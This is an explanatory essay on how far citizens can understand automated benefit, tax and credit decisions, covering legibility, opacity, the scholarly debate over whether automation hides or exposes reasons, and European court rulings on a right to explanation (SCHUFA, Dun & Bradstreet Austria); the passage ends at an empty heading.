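# Can citizens understand decisions made by automated government and credit systems?

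## What it means for a citizen to understand an automated decision

*Algorithmic administration* is the use of software by governments and lenders to make, recommend or prioritise decisions about individuals, such as who gets a benefit, who owes a debt, who receives a visa and who qualifies for credit. *Building and Eroding the Citizen–State Relationship in the Era of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Parviainen, Koski and colleagues, 2025) traces the automation of welfare states back to the early 1970s. The share of decisions that software makes alone has since grown. Roehl and Crompvoets (2025), in *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy*, studied four areas of Danish administration in 2019 and 2020. In three of them (illness benefits, farm subsidies and the valuation of property for tax), software made 70 to 80% of decisions with no official taking part.

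Critics say these systems have made decisions harder to understand and to challenge. This is difficult to test, partly because "understand" covers three questions that can have different answers: whether anyone could explain the decision, whether anyone did, and whether the person affected understood the explanation. A tax office may use a model that its statisticians can fully explain and still send out letters with no explanation, or it may send a detailed explanation that hardly anyone can follow.

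### Legibility, from above and from below

A useful term here is "legibility", which the political scientist James C. Scott used in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) for how easily officials can read the society they govern. Premodern rulers knew very little about who their subjects were, where they lived, what they owned or what they grew. To tax and conscript people, officials replaced local customs with standard ones that an outsider could record, such as permanent surnames, uniform weights and maps of land ownership.

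Scott's simplest example, in his later essay for Cato Unbound, *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), is a small road between Durham and Guilford in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, and several other towns nearby have their own Durham Road. These names work well for locals but would confuse an ambulance dispatcher, so the state calls it Route 77 on its maps. Scott also counts the delivery of welfare benefits among the uses of legibility. But legibility can also do harm. France once taxed houses by their doors and windows, because an assessor could count these from the street. Peasants responded by building houses with fewer openings, and their health suffered for more than a century. Software that assesses a claim from a few boxes on a form is in much the same position as that assessor. Scott thought large companies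 simplify at least as drastically as states do, since for them simplification has to be profitable, so the idea applies to lenders too.

How legible a system is depends on who is reading it. The layout of Bruges in 1500 confused visiting traders but was clear to anyone who grew up there. When officials redesign a system, they can make it clearer to themselves but more confusing to the people who live under it. Scott writes that under new systems of land ownership, "what was simplifying to an official was mystifying to most cultivators." The state could keep track of villagers more easily, but villagers found the state harder to understand because they now had to deal with title deeds, fees, clerks and lawyers.

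Later writers reversed the meaning of *legibility* to describe the second problem. *Human-Data Interaction* (Mortier, Haddadi and colleagues, 2014) argued that data and algorithms should be legible to the people they concern, and that transparency alone would not achieve this because the processes are technical and their implications hard to grasp. *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists* (Malgieri and Comandé, 2017) brought the term into European data protection law. In this reversed sense, *legibility to citizens* is how far an affected person can find out and understand that an authority has made a decision, what rule and facts it was based on, and how to challenge it.

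### Five things a person may or may not know

Joan, an invented claimant, works part-time in a school kitchen and claims help with her rent. The benefit goes to people whose earnings over the last four weeks average £400 a week or less. Joan earned £360 in three of those weeks and £560 in the fourth, when her employer paid her £200 in wages it had owed her since the spring. Her average is £410, so the authority refuses her claim. She might know five separate things about the decision.

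1. *That the authority has decided something.* Joan gets a letter, so she knows. Someone whose file a program has picked out for investigation may not, and neither may a borrower to whom a lender's website never shows its cheapest loan.
2. *That software took part.* Telling people this, like telling them of the decision itself, is called *notice*. It bears on what sort of mistake to look for. A clerk who mistypes a figure spoils one claim, while a program that mishandles back pay does so for everyone who received back pay that month.
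3. *The rule.* Here it is the £400 limit, together with the four-week average.
4. *The facts that the authority used.* Joan needs to see all four payslips. From the average alone she could not tell that one unusual week caused the refusal.
5. *How to challenge the decision*: whom to write to, by what date, and with what evidence.

A person can know some of these and not others. If Joan knows the rule but not the facts, she will be baffled, since she normally earns £360. If she knows everything except the fifth, she has a grievance but doesn't know what to do about it. Mortier and colleagues made a similar distinction for personal data. They thought it fairly easy to make people aware that someone is collecting data about them, but much harder to make them aware of the data itself and what follows from it.

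A citizen can have all five and still lack *contestability*, the practical ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it corrected. Joan's objection also has to be legible to the authority, in Scott's original sense. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) argues, from 22 documents about public consultation on three American systems, that agencies record the input that fits their categories and filter out the rest, above all demands not to use a system at all. The paper studied consultation, not individual appeals, but an appeal form with no box for back pay would have a similar effect.

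Joan can have the information without understanding it. A reasonable test of understanding is whether she can use the information to tell what would have changed the outcome and to notice if the authority had made a mistake.

### One claimant, three kinds of system

How much an honest explanation could give Joan depends on what kind of software the authority runs.

With *rule-based automation*, the software applies conditions that people wrote in advance, as in the refusal above. An explanation that gives the limit, the four payslips, the sum and the result is complete, because the program did nothing beyond this arithmetic. It can also include a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. Had Joan earned £40 less over the four weeks, she would have qualified. Parviainen and colleagues report that most decision systems in public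 services are rule-based, though the studies they rely on date from 2019 and 2020, before language models came into wide use.

Suppose instead that the authority accepts Joan's claim but, before paying, calculates a *risk score*, an estimate based on past cases of how likely the claim is to contain an error. If the score is above 30%, the authority holds the payment until an investigator has looked at the claim. A common method, logistic regression, adds up weighted facts and converts the total, *s*, into a probability using the formula 1/(1 + e^−s). Say the sum starts at −3.0 and Joan's file adds 1.1 for a recent jump in earnings, 0.8 for a change of address and 0.4 for a second employer. The total is −0.7, which gives a probability of about 33%, so the authority holds her payment.

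An honest explanation could list these facts and weights, the cut-off, and the past claims from which the developers estimated the weights. It could add that without the jump in earnings her score would have been about 14%. But it could not include a finding about Joan herself. If the model is accurate on average, about 33 of every hundred claims with her score contain an error, and nothing in the model shows whether hers is one of them. The true answer to "why me?" is that her claim resembles other people's. The counterfactual does not help her much either, because she cannot undo the back pay. It gives her no *recourse*, meaning something she could change about her own situation to get a better outcome next time.

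The weights in this example are few enough to read. A real system of this type is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) classes it as a "glass-box" system because auditors can inspect its weights and see which facts raise a score, though this does not mean that families can. In a "black-box" system, even experts cannot usefully inspect what the model has learned. The difference between the two is one of degree. If Joan's authority used a black-box model, it could still rerun her file with one fact changed and report the new score, but it could not show her how the weights added up to that score.

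The third possibility is a *language model*, software that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text of its own. The authority gives the model Joan's forms, payslips and emails along with the benefit rules, and the model produces a recommended decision and a paragraph of reasons. Joan would probably find this the easiest of the three to read, and it might even discuss the back pay. But the model generated the paragraph in the same way as the recommendation, and the paragraph may not be a *faithful explanation*, one that reports what actually produced the decision. Something else in the file, perhaps the wording of an angry email, could have tipped the recommendation towards refusal, even if the paragraph gave the £400 limit as the reason.

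If the stated reasons are correct in law and the figures are right, the refusal is justified whatever produced it, and an official can check that without knowing anything about the model. But if Joan suspects that the authority treats people like her worse than others, she needs the real cause, which a good justification may hide. An honest explanation would therefore include the documents and instructions that the authority gave the model, the model's version and full output, what the official did with that output, and whether the recommendation changed when someone altered a fact and ran the model again. It would also make clear that the model wrote the reasons, and how far anyone had checked them. Such records would help an auditor more than they would help Joan. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists auditability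 and legibility as separate principles for managing AI agents, which are systems that act as well as produce text. The separation is sensible because the person affected may be unable to follow a log that lets an engineer reconstruct every step.

Written rules do not always make a decision clear, and some learned models can be explained to the people they affect. Roehl and Crompvoets found that Danish farmers often received 10 to 15 pages of detailed text and maps explaining a subsidy decision. The system behind these letters combined written rules with machine learning. The letters were formally complete, but the researchers judged them incomprehensible in practice to the average recipient. Danish property valuations come from a machine-learning model that uses more than 100 data points. The model compares each home with 15 nearby properties, and the letter to the owner describes the most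 important differences. A head of department told the researchers that more aggressive methods would have given better results, but that the agency had chosen this one because it could explain it. An authority therefore has some choice in how explainable its decisions are, though a more explainable method may be less accurate.

### Four sources of opacity

Joan may be unable to see why she lost her benefit for several reasons. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, a lack of the skill to read code, and the complexity of machine learning at scale. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) extends her scheme to the oversight of AI and keeps her main point, that different kinds of opacity need different remedies.

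Secrecy is the only one of these barriers that an authority could remove immediately. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) identifies two standard excuses for secrecy, trade secrets and the fear that people will game the system, and builds on earlier work arguing that people have limited power to game even a fully transparent system. Joan, for example, cannot alter the payslips her employer files, even if she knows the £400 limit. But knowing that a change of address adds 0.8 to a fraud score might tempt someone to hide a move, so the fear of gaming sometimes justifies secrecy, though an authority would have to make that case for each fact it withholds.

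There is also reason to expect more secrecy from some systems than from others. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) argues that law must be public to work, since people cannot follow rules they do not know, whereas algorithmic governance can be just as effective when nobody knows the rules. For example, an income limit deters hopeless claims only if claimants have heard of it, while a fraud score can work without claimants knowing about it.

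Disclosure does little about the second source. If the authority sent Joan its source code, she would still need an adviser to explain it. With the third source, even the adviser may be unable to help, and the remedies are a simpler model or systematic testing from outside. Parviainen and colleagues add that some machine learning systems keep changing. An explanation that was correct when the letter went out may not fit the model in use at the time of the appeal, unless the authority has kept the old version.

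The complexity of the law itself is a fourth obstacle. Joan's £200 might count as earnings in the week she received it or in the spring, when she did the work. If it counts in the spring, her average is £360 and she qualifies. The answer is in regulations and perhaps case law, so disclosing how the software works would not settle the question. The relevant code could be a single public line that adds four payslips and divides by four. Joan could understand that line completely and still not know whether it is lawful. Parviainen and colleagues make the general point that teaching citizens to read code does not help them judge whether a decision is legal.

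This kind of opacity is much older than computers. Scott recounts that in the Mekong Delta under French rule, Vietnamese secretaries and interpreters who understood the new land title deeds and fees occasionally became landlords to whole villages of people who thought the land they had cleared was common and free to take.

### What a fall in understanding would have to be measured against

To judge whether automation has reduced understanding, we need a comparison, most obviously with the same decisions made by people under the same law. A survey showing that most claimants cannot explain a refusal by software is little evidence about the effect of software unless claimants refused by a clerk have been asked the same questions. Human officials may be no easier to understand, and the reason a clerk gives may not be the real one either.

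It is hard to compare fairly how well people understand automated and human decisions. The Danish systems finish the straightforward cases and pass the complex ones, or those with missing data, to an official. Comparing today's automated decisions with today's human ones would therefore favour the software, because people with simple cases have less to understand. Comparing the years before and after automation avoids that problem, but an authority may introduce software at the same time as it rewrites its rules or closes its counters. If claimants then understand less, the cause may be the fourth source of opacity or the loss of the counter rather than the software.

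The comparison would also have to treat the five things separately, since some could improve while others got worse. If software printed the rule and the figures in every letter, more people might know why a claim failed, while fewer might know that a risk score had been used to select them beforehand. Roehl and Crompvoets found some support for the first effect. In all four Danish cases, standard texts seemed to make the written reasons more complete and, to some extent, easier to follow. But their evidence came from interviews with managers, specialists and caseworkers, from internal documents, and from watching officials at work. This evidence is about the quality of the letters. To compare understanding, researchers would need to study the farmers and home-owners who received them.

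## Arguments that automation hides reasons, and arguments that it exposes them

Scholars were debating whether automation hides or exposes the reasons for official decisions well before they had much evidence. Those who think it hides them mostly describe what happens to the law, or to human judgment, when a program takes over. Those who think it exposes them mostly start from the view that we overrate the explanations human officials give. The first group is often thinking of a claimant reading a decision letter, and the second of an expert with access to the system.

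### Where the clerk's judgment went

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) follows two Dutch agencies through automation. Before computers, officials in the student grants department dealt with people directly and in practice decided who got what. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called such officials street-level bureaucrats. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One department head saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

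Computers arrived in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal, and after a new law in 1986 the computer made the decision and printed it. A person looked at the case only if the student objected. Speeding fines were also automated after 1990, when cameras began to record number plates and a central agency sent out fixed penalties. A prosecutor could once reduce a fine if a road sign had been missing, but the new law on fines did not allow this. At first the penalty notice did not give the agency's telephone number.

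Judgment in these agencies had moved to the software's designers, who had to decide what vague terms in the law meant. In the grants system, for instance, designers interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court rejected. Bovens and Zouridis call this kind of agency a "system-level bureaucracy".

In 1960 the student could talk to the official who decided, but the rule about cars was unwritten, so she could not have planned around it. By 1990 the rule was fixed and the agency could have published it, but the people who had interpreted it never met a student. Bovens and Zouridis thought the new systems were less arbitrary in one way, because a program ignores what an official might happen to see out of the window, but more arbitrary in another, because it also ignores circumstances that nobody foresaw. They wanted agencies to put their decision trees and checklists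 online and to let people plead hardship. So they argued that automation exposes the rule if the agency publishes it, and otherwise hides it more than before. They had in mind large agencies that process standard cases under if-then laws. Zouridis and Bovens (2020) later applied the idea to organisations that use data science, where there may be no decision tree to publish.

### Law that changes in translation

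In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that turning law into code often changes the law without anyone deciding to change it. Programmers rarely know much about benefits policy, programming languages capture less nuance than human languages, and yes-or-no questions are easier to code than decisions that weigh several factors. For example, American food stamp rules limited unemployed adults without children to three months of help, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. A programmer might be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions.

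Her main case is Colorado's benefits system, which the state launched in September 2004. By April 2007, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One of them denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that were not in any federal or state law. Although newspapers reported this, the state took about two years to correct it. The error rate in food stamp decisions rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% a year after it, when the national rate was 5.5%.

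American agencies normally have to publish a new rule and invite comments before it binds anyone. In Colorado nobody could comment, because nobody knew that the rules had changed. Citron gives the hypothetical case of a woman of sixty who loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then sleeps on the street. Federal law counts her as homeless, which can entitle her to more food stamps. The caseworker has to pick her living situation from a list in the system and enter whether she is a "beggar", a question that no federal or state policy called for. The system then classifies her as not homeless. The caseworker may have misunderstood the stay with the sister, the programmers may have coded the definition wrongly, or the answer about begging may have counted against her. Neither she nor the caseworker can find out which, because the designers left out an audit trail, a record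 of the facts and rules behind each step. In practice, some notices gave no grounds for ending a benefit, and one family received 71 conflicting notices about Medicaid in six months.

The Colorado case shows that code can change policy without anyone noticing. It is weaker evidence that code does so more than people do, since caseworkers also misread and bend rules. The figure of 900 also supports the argument that automation exposes errors. Citron took it from release notes in which the state recorded its corrections to the software, and it is hard to imagine a similar list of the mistakes caseworkers in Colorado's 64 counties made before 2004. The difference seems to be that a coding error affects everyone it applies to until someone corrects it, but leaves traces that an investigator can count.

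Automation also makes errors less expensive to correct than they seem. To decide how much of a hearing the state owes someone, American courts weigh the person's interest and the likely gain in accuracy against the cost, a test from the Supreme Court case *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Under this test, an expert who can read the code will nearly always cost too much for one claim. Citron objects that the test includes the full cost but only a small part of the benefit, because correcting a fault the expert finds helps every later claimant at almost no extra cost. If the program in Joan's case mishandles back pay, an expert's fee could easily exceed the value of her rent claim and still be worth paying for the authority.

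In Colorado, eligibility workers reviewed and finalised the computer's decisions, but large numbers of wrong ones still got through. Citron attributes this to automation bias, a tendency to trust a computer's answer and not to look for evidence against it.

### Systems that nobody can follow

An expert with enough time could have read Colorado's rules. The legal philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), worries about systems where even that would fail. By "algocracy" he means government in which algorithms structure and limit the ways that people can take part. He sets aside "hiddenness", the covert collection and use of personal data, and concentrates on "opacity", by which he means that human reason cannot follow how the system works. His argument has three steps:

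1. A legitimate way of making public decisions must allow people to take part in it and to comprehend it.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithmic systems limits how far people can do either.
3. That reliance is therefore a threat to legitimate decision-making.

His example is an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space. The workers know roughly how the system works and why the company wants it, but they can't find anything without a route from the computer.

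Danaher thinks an authority that respects people as equals must let them examine and criticise the factors its programs use, though not every technical detail. It would not be enough for taxpayers to know that a program picks out likely tax evaders. He accepts that developers could in principle build systems that allow this scrutiny, but expects them to struggle. He cites secrecy and the complexity of machine learning, both of which Burrell also named, and adds that new programs are built on top of old ones by other teams, so a result may come from the interaction of many parts, none of which explains it alone.

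The second step is a factual claim about a change over time, and Danaher supports it with mechanisms and examples, not measurements. It is not obvious that past decisions were easier to understand. A taxpayer whom an inspector chose on a hunch could not examine the factors behind that choice either. And if the first step requires ordinary citizens to really comprehend decisions, much of administration failed to meet that standard long before computers. Danaher does not want to ban such systems, which he thinks can decide more accurately than people and perhaps with less prejudice, but he claims that these gains may come with a loss of comprehension.

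### Are machines held to a double standard?

The case for automation starts with doubts about how well people explain their own decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people who give reasons are not reporting the mental process behind their decision. A loan officer may take a dislike to a scruffy applicant within seconds and later sincerely cite the applicant's income as the reason. We accept a few sentences of this kind from judges and officials, so the paper considers it a double standard to demand the inner workings of a machine. Meeting that demand might also reduce accuracy. The paper criticises a House of Lords committee that in 2018 wanted regulators to be able to insist on more transparent AI in some fields even if it was less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation but disagree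 with others about what the explanation should contain.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill rejects the double standard argument, which Hill reduces to two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if this is true, it is a mistake to be concerned that opaque AI should be more transparent.

The first premise overlooks that people can question a human official. If a clerk refuses Joan, she can ask whether he noticed that £200 of her wages was back pay. His answer may not reveal his real reason, but she learns whether he knew about the back pay, and he may change his mind on the spot. Hill thinks the worry about AI has always been that it is opaque in a different way from people, not that it is more opaque. There is some truth in this, because most of us have long practice at guessing when an official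 is hasty or prejudiced, but none at guessing how a neural network goes wrong.

As for the second premise, if clerks really are as opaque as neural networks, we could just as well conclude that clerks should explain themselves better. It may also be right to hold software to a higher standard, as Günther and Kasirzadeh argue for some kinds of situation in *Algorithmic and human decision making*. One obvious reason seems to be that a program's errors can affect many people.

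*What's in the Box?* (Olsen, Slosser and colleagues, 2019) argues on legal grounds for holding human and automated decisions to the same standard. European administrative law has long required authorities to give reasons that connect the facts to the law, originally so that people could challenge decisions in court. When a Danish municipality refuses to compensate a parent for earnings lost in caring for a sick child, it may have to explain why the illness is not "serious, chronic or long-term". It does not have to describe what went on in the caseworker's brain, so the paper argues that it should not have to supply a program's mathematics either. Olsen and colleagues propose an "administrative Turing test", under which an authority could use algorithmic decisions only if a caseworker could not immediately tell them from human ones. The test might catch letters that misapply the statute,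 but it could not catch an explanation that misrepresents how the decision was made, which is the risk Joan ran with the language model.

American law also requires little, according to the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr. Their *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019) distinguishes "fishbowl" transparency, which lets the public see what government is doing, from "reasoned" transparency, which obliges government to justify it. They conclude that neither requires anything close to full disclosure, and that an agency can meet the demand for reasons by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. Danaher considers a similar general rationale too little. They could both be right, since Coglianese and Lehr describe what the law requires and Danaher describes what citizens deserve. But if they are, an authority can comply with the law and leave Joan no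 better informed.

### Who can question the code

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that software can expose discrimination that would stay hidden in human decisions. A manager who rejects an applicant because of her sex can give another reason, and may even believe it, so the discrimination is hard to prove. With an algorithm, an investigator can examine what developers trained it to predict and which data they used, then change one fact, such as the applicant's sex, and run it again, which nobody can do with a manager. The paper adds that for this to work, the law would have to make organisations keep the records and open them to scrutiny.

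Citron describes what happens without such a law. The designers of the Colorado and Texas benefits systems could have included audit trails but chose not to. When someone requested the Texas system's data model, the state agency refused. The attorney general upheld the refusal in 2004, reasoning that disclosure would reveal confidential client information. Citron replies that the parts of the code containing the rules and logic held no such information.

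So an outsider can examine code more rigorously than they can question a clerk, but only with access, skill and time, and a claimant like Joan usually has none of these. She benefits if an auditor, a journalist or a lawyer finds a fault and the authority corrects it. Authorities may also be more willing to correct some faults than others. Citron expects that officials might study and fix the matching program behind the American "No Fly" list if a terrorist got past it, but probably would not if it stopped a four-year-old child.

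### Why authorities owe people explanations

Whether an auditor's understanding of a system is enough depends on what explanations are for. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) bases the right on an interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent one's interests to those who decide and to advance them. Before a decision, people need to know the rules so they can plan. Afterwards, they need to know how the authority applied the rules so they can correct a mistake or hold someone responsible. If Joan had known that the authority counts wages in the week they arrive, she could have claimed a month later and qualified. Now that it has refused her, she needs the four payslips to argue that the £200 belongs to the spring. On this account, software cannot be defended by pointing out that clerks explain things badly, because the people clerks refuse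 have the same interest in self-advocacy.

Seth Lazar, also a philosopher, starts from the legitimacy of power. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) describes his view that those who design and deploy systems that govern people owe the public reasons sufficient for a reasonable person to determine that the governing is legitimate. They owe these reasons to the political community, not just to the person refused. An authority might therefore fulfill much of its duty with a *system-level explanation*, an account of how a system works for everyone, even if Joan never reads it.

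A secret rule fails on both Vredenburgh's and Lazar's accounts. Lazar might accept a fraud score that gives claimants nothing to act on if the authority has published its factors and test results, while Vredenburgh would have more reason to object. Vredenburgh's account offers less to people who cannot change their circumstances, though they could still use an explanation to expose a mistake. Lazar's depends on how many people can judge the published reasons. If only a few specialists can, everyone else has to trust them, and Danaher also objects to rule by an expert minority.

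Abiri is interested in whether people actually recognise power as rightful. Where an authority cannot explain each decision, he would accept published principles, short plain-language letters when the consequences are serious, and a reliable way to have a decision reviewed. He relies on research that finds people more willing to accept a decision against them when they get an explanation they can understand. Their acceptance may not show that they understand the decision, however, since a clear and courteous letter might also persuade someone to accept a decision that is wrong.

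### What we should find if each side is right

Neither side set out its argument as a list of forecasts, but these seem to follow.

| Where to look | If automation hides reasons | If automation exposes reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the software | Programs apply rules that no law contains, and the errors last for years | Errors come to light sooner than clerks' errors did, and one correction fixes every case |
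| Letters | They omit the rule or the facts more often than clerks' letters did | They give the rule and the facts more often and more consistently |
| Front-line staff | They cannot say how the system reached a result | They can look up the record and explain it |
| Outside investigators | They cannot get the code or records, or cannot make sense of them | They establish causes, including discrimination, that they could not have proved against clerks |
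| People affected | Fewer can spot a mistake than among people refused by a clerk | At least as many can |
| Appeals | People with good cases do not appeal, or reviewers defer to the computer | Records help people win, and their wins lead to corrections for others |

If Kleinberg and colleagues are right about investigators and Citron is right about claimants, automation will make decisions clearer to experts but more obscure to the people who receive them. Danaher's argument also implies that people would understand decisions based on machine learning less well than decisions based on written rules. The double-standard argument instead suggests that people refused by a clerk understand the decision about as little as people refused by a program.

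Surveys that ask people how well they understand a decision would not settle whether automation hides reasons or exposes them. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues trace the demand for transparent algorithms to a mistaken belief that we understand how other people decide. If they are right, people will tend to overrate their understanding of a clerk's decision, and automation will look worse in such surveys than it is.

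## What explanation laws require authorities and lenders to say

Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to defend themselves. If so, someone must be obliged to provide them. Laws differ in what triggers this obligation. An American lender must give reasons when it turns someone down, however it reached the decision. In the European Union, the main duty depends on whether a human took a real part in the decision. A Canadian federal department must explain a decision even if software only assisted an official. A legal right to an explanation does not show that anyone received one. In the two leading European cases, the people who asked for an explanation were still in court more than five years later.

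### The European dispute over a right to explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied to companies and public authorities since 2018. It covers any software that processes personal data, from an income test to a neural network. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a *solely automated decision*, meaning one with legal or similarly serious effects and no meaningful human involvement. It allows such decisions only when a contract makes them necessary, the law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. When the basis is a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, as it normally would for a benefit, that law must provide the safeguards, so a claimant's protection varies by country.

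Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR require an organisation to disclose any solely automated decision-making and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and envisaged consequences for the person. Article 13 applies when the organisation collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks for the information. Neither these articles nor Article 22 contain the word "explanation". It appears in recital 71, part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the regulation but is not binding by itself.

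Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2017) that the General Data Protection Regulation would effectively create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017). They pointed out that an organisation can describe how a system works before it makes a decision, but can give an *individual explanation* of why a person received a particular outcome only afterwards. Articles 13 and 14 require information when the organisation obtains the data, which is too early for an individual explanation. A person can use Article 15 after the decision, but it has the same wording, which refers to "envisaged" consequences, meaning ones still to come. The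 legislators had also put explanation in the recital but left it out of the safeguards in Article 22, which suggested that they had not meant to make it compulsory. On this reading, people could demand only a general account of how the system works.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), arguing that the information must be meaningful to the person who receives it and enable them to use their rights, including the right to contest. They also doubted that general and individual explanations are so separate. If a program always gives the same output for the same input, a full account of how it works, together with the person's data, is enough to work out why it gave that result. Joan's refusal can be explained this way, using the £400 limit and the four payslips. A full account would help her less if the model had hundreds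 of weights, because she might be unable to work through it.

If Wachter and her colleagues were right, a credit bureau could meet its duty with a web page listing the kinds of data it uses.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau, sells scores to banks, shops and telephone companies. By its own count, it holds data on about 68 million people, nearly all the country's adults. In July 2018, a woman known in the court papers as OQ applied for a loan of €5,000. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, SCHUFA sent the lender a score of 85.96%, using a scorecard it had built for that lender's loans. The lender classed this as "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan, although SCHUFA had no record of any missed payment.

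When OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it outlined its methods in general terms but said that the individual elements and their weights were trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection regulator in the state of Hesse accepted this in 2020. That left OQ with nobody to ask, because the lender that had refused her did not know how the score was calculated, and SCHUFA, which did know, had not made the decision.

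OQ appealed, and a court in Wiesbaden referred the problem to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts. The CJEU (2023) ruled that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. Calculating a score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse consumers with poor scores a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, there would be a gap in protection, since the lender generally does not have the information that Article 15 requires. It also held that Article 22 prohibits solely automated decisions in principle, so people do not have to object before it protects them.

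A case therefore stays within Article 22 even if a bank employee signs whatever the score implies, because the bureau has already made the decision. It is less clear how this applies to a public authority that produces its own scores. If Joan's authority calculates her risk score and one of its own investigators then looks at the claim, the scoring and the review happen in the same organisation, so there is no gap between two organisations to close. A court might accept the investigator as meaningful human involvement, or it might want to know how often investigators depart from what the score suggests.

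### A phone contract for €10 a month

The second case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract. The credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her automatically and found her not creditworthy enough. The regulator ordered the bureau to give her meaningful information about the logic involved, and in October 2019 a court found, in a final judgment, that it had failed to do so. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the judgment, but the city refused, saying the bureau had done enough, even though it had sent her nothing new since the judgment.

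The bureau had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score showed that she had very good credit standing, but there were clear signs that the bureau had profiled her differently for the phone company, as someone who could not be relied on to pay €10 a month.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. Its reasoning was close to Selbst and Powles's. People have a right to contest a solely automated decision and cannot really do so without understanding the reasons for it, so the information they get under Article 15 has to make this possible.

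The ruling also requires the organisation to explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It must do this even if its system is complicated. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, since few people could follow either. For a credit profile like CK's, a national court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which describes how far different data would have changed the result. A bureau might tell someone, for instance, that she would have passed with one fewer loan.

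The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful, but a customer would find it hard to check whether it was. To make checking possible, an expert for the Vienna court had proposed that the bureau give CK her data, the formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The bureau would also give her a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could test whether the rule really gave those results.

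The CJEU did not adopt this list as a minimum. It said that CK could check her stored data through the ordinary right of access, and that the bureau had to explain any difference between the score it showed her and the one used to refuse her. CK can follow such an explanation, but she may not be able to verify it. A true counterfactual can also omit relevant factors. For example, one fewer loan might have been enough to avoid the refusal, even though her neighbourhood also lowered her score.

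The judges ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian provision that normally ruled out access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with this. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on the consumer law blog Recent ECL, pointed out that consumers still had no direct right to the weights. They depend on an authority to examine the weights first, but the company must now justify withholding them to that authority.

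### What national courts did next

In April 2025 a regional court in Bavaria, LG Bayreuth (2025), went further than the CJEU. It held that the explanation must cover which data affect a score, how, and with what weight, and that trade secrecy did not justify withholding this information.

OQ's case returned to Wiesbaden, where the court ruled in her favour in late 2025, more than seven years after her loan application. According to PPC Land, SCHUFA has to rank the factors by their influence on her score, tell her how changes in her data would alter it, and explain why 85.96% counted as high risk. It may keep its formulas and comparison groups secret. In April 2025 SCHUFA had announced a new score that customers would be able to calculate themselves, and the judges saw no remaining legitimate interest in secrecy. They ordered the regulator to act but let it choose how, so the judgment did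 not itself give OQ an explanation.

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court has limited who is entitled to an explanation (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). A mail-order company looked up a man's credit rating in April 2019, and two years later he asked the credit bureau for information. A lower court ruled that he was entitled to an explanation because companies generally rely on such ratings. The Supreme Administrative Court annulled that judgment in June 2026 because the lower court had not established that anyone had made a concrete automated decision about him.

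This follows from the wording of Article 15, but it creates a circular problem. If a website lets a shopper pay only in advance, he may suspect that a score was the reason, and asking the bureau is an obvious way to find out. But to get an explanation, he may first have to show that there was a decision. He lacks the first of the five things a person may or may not know, and this can keep him from learning the other four.

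### SCHUFA's new score

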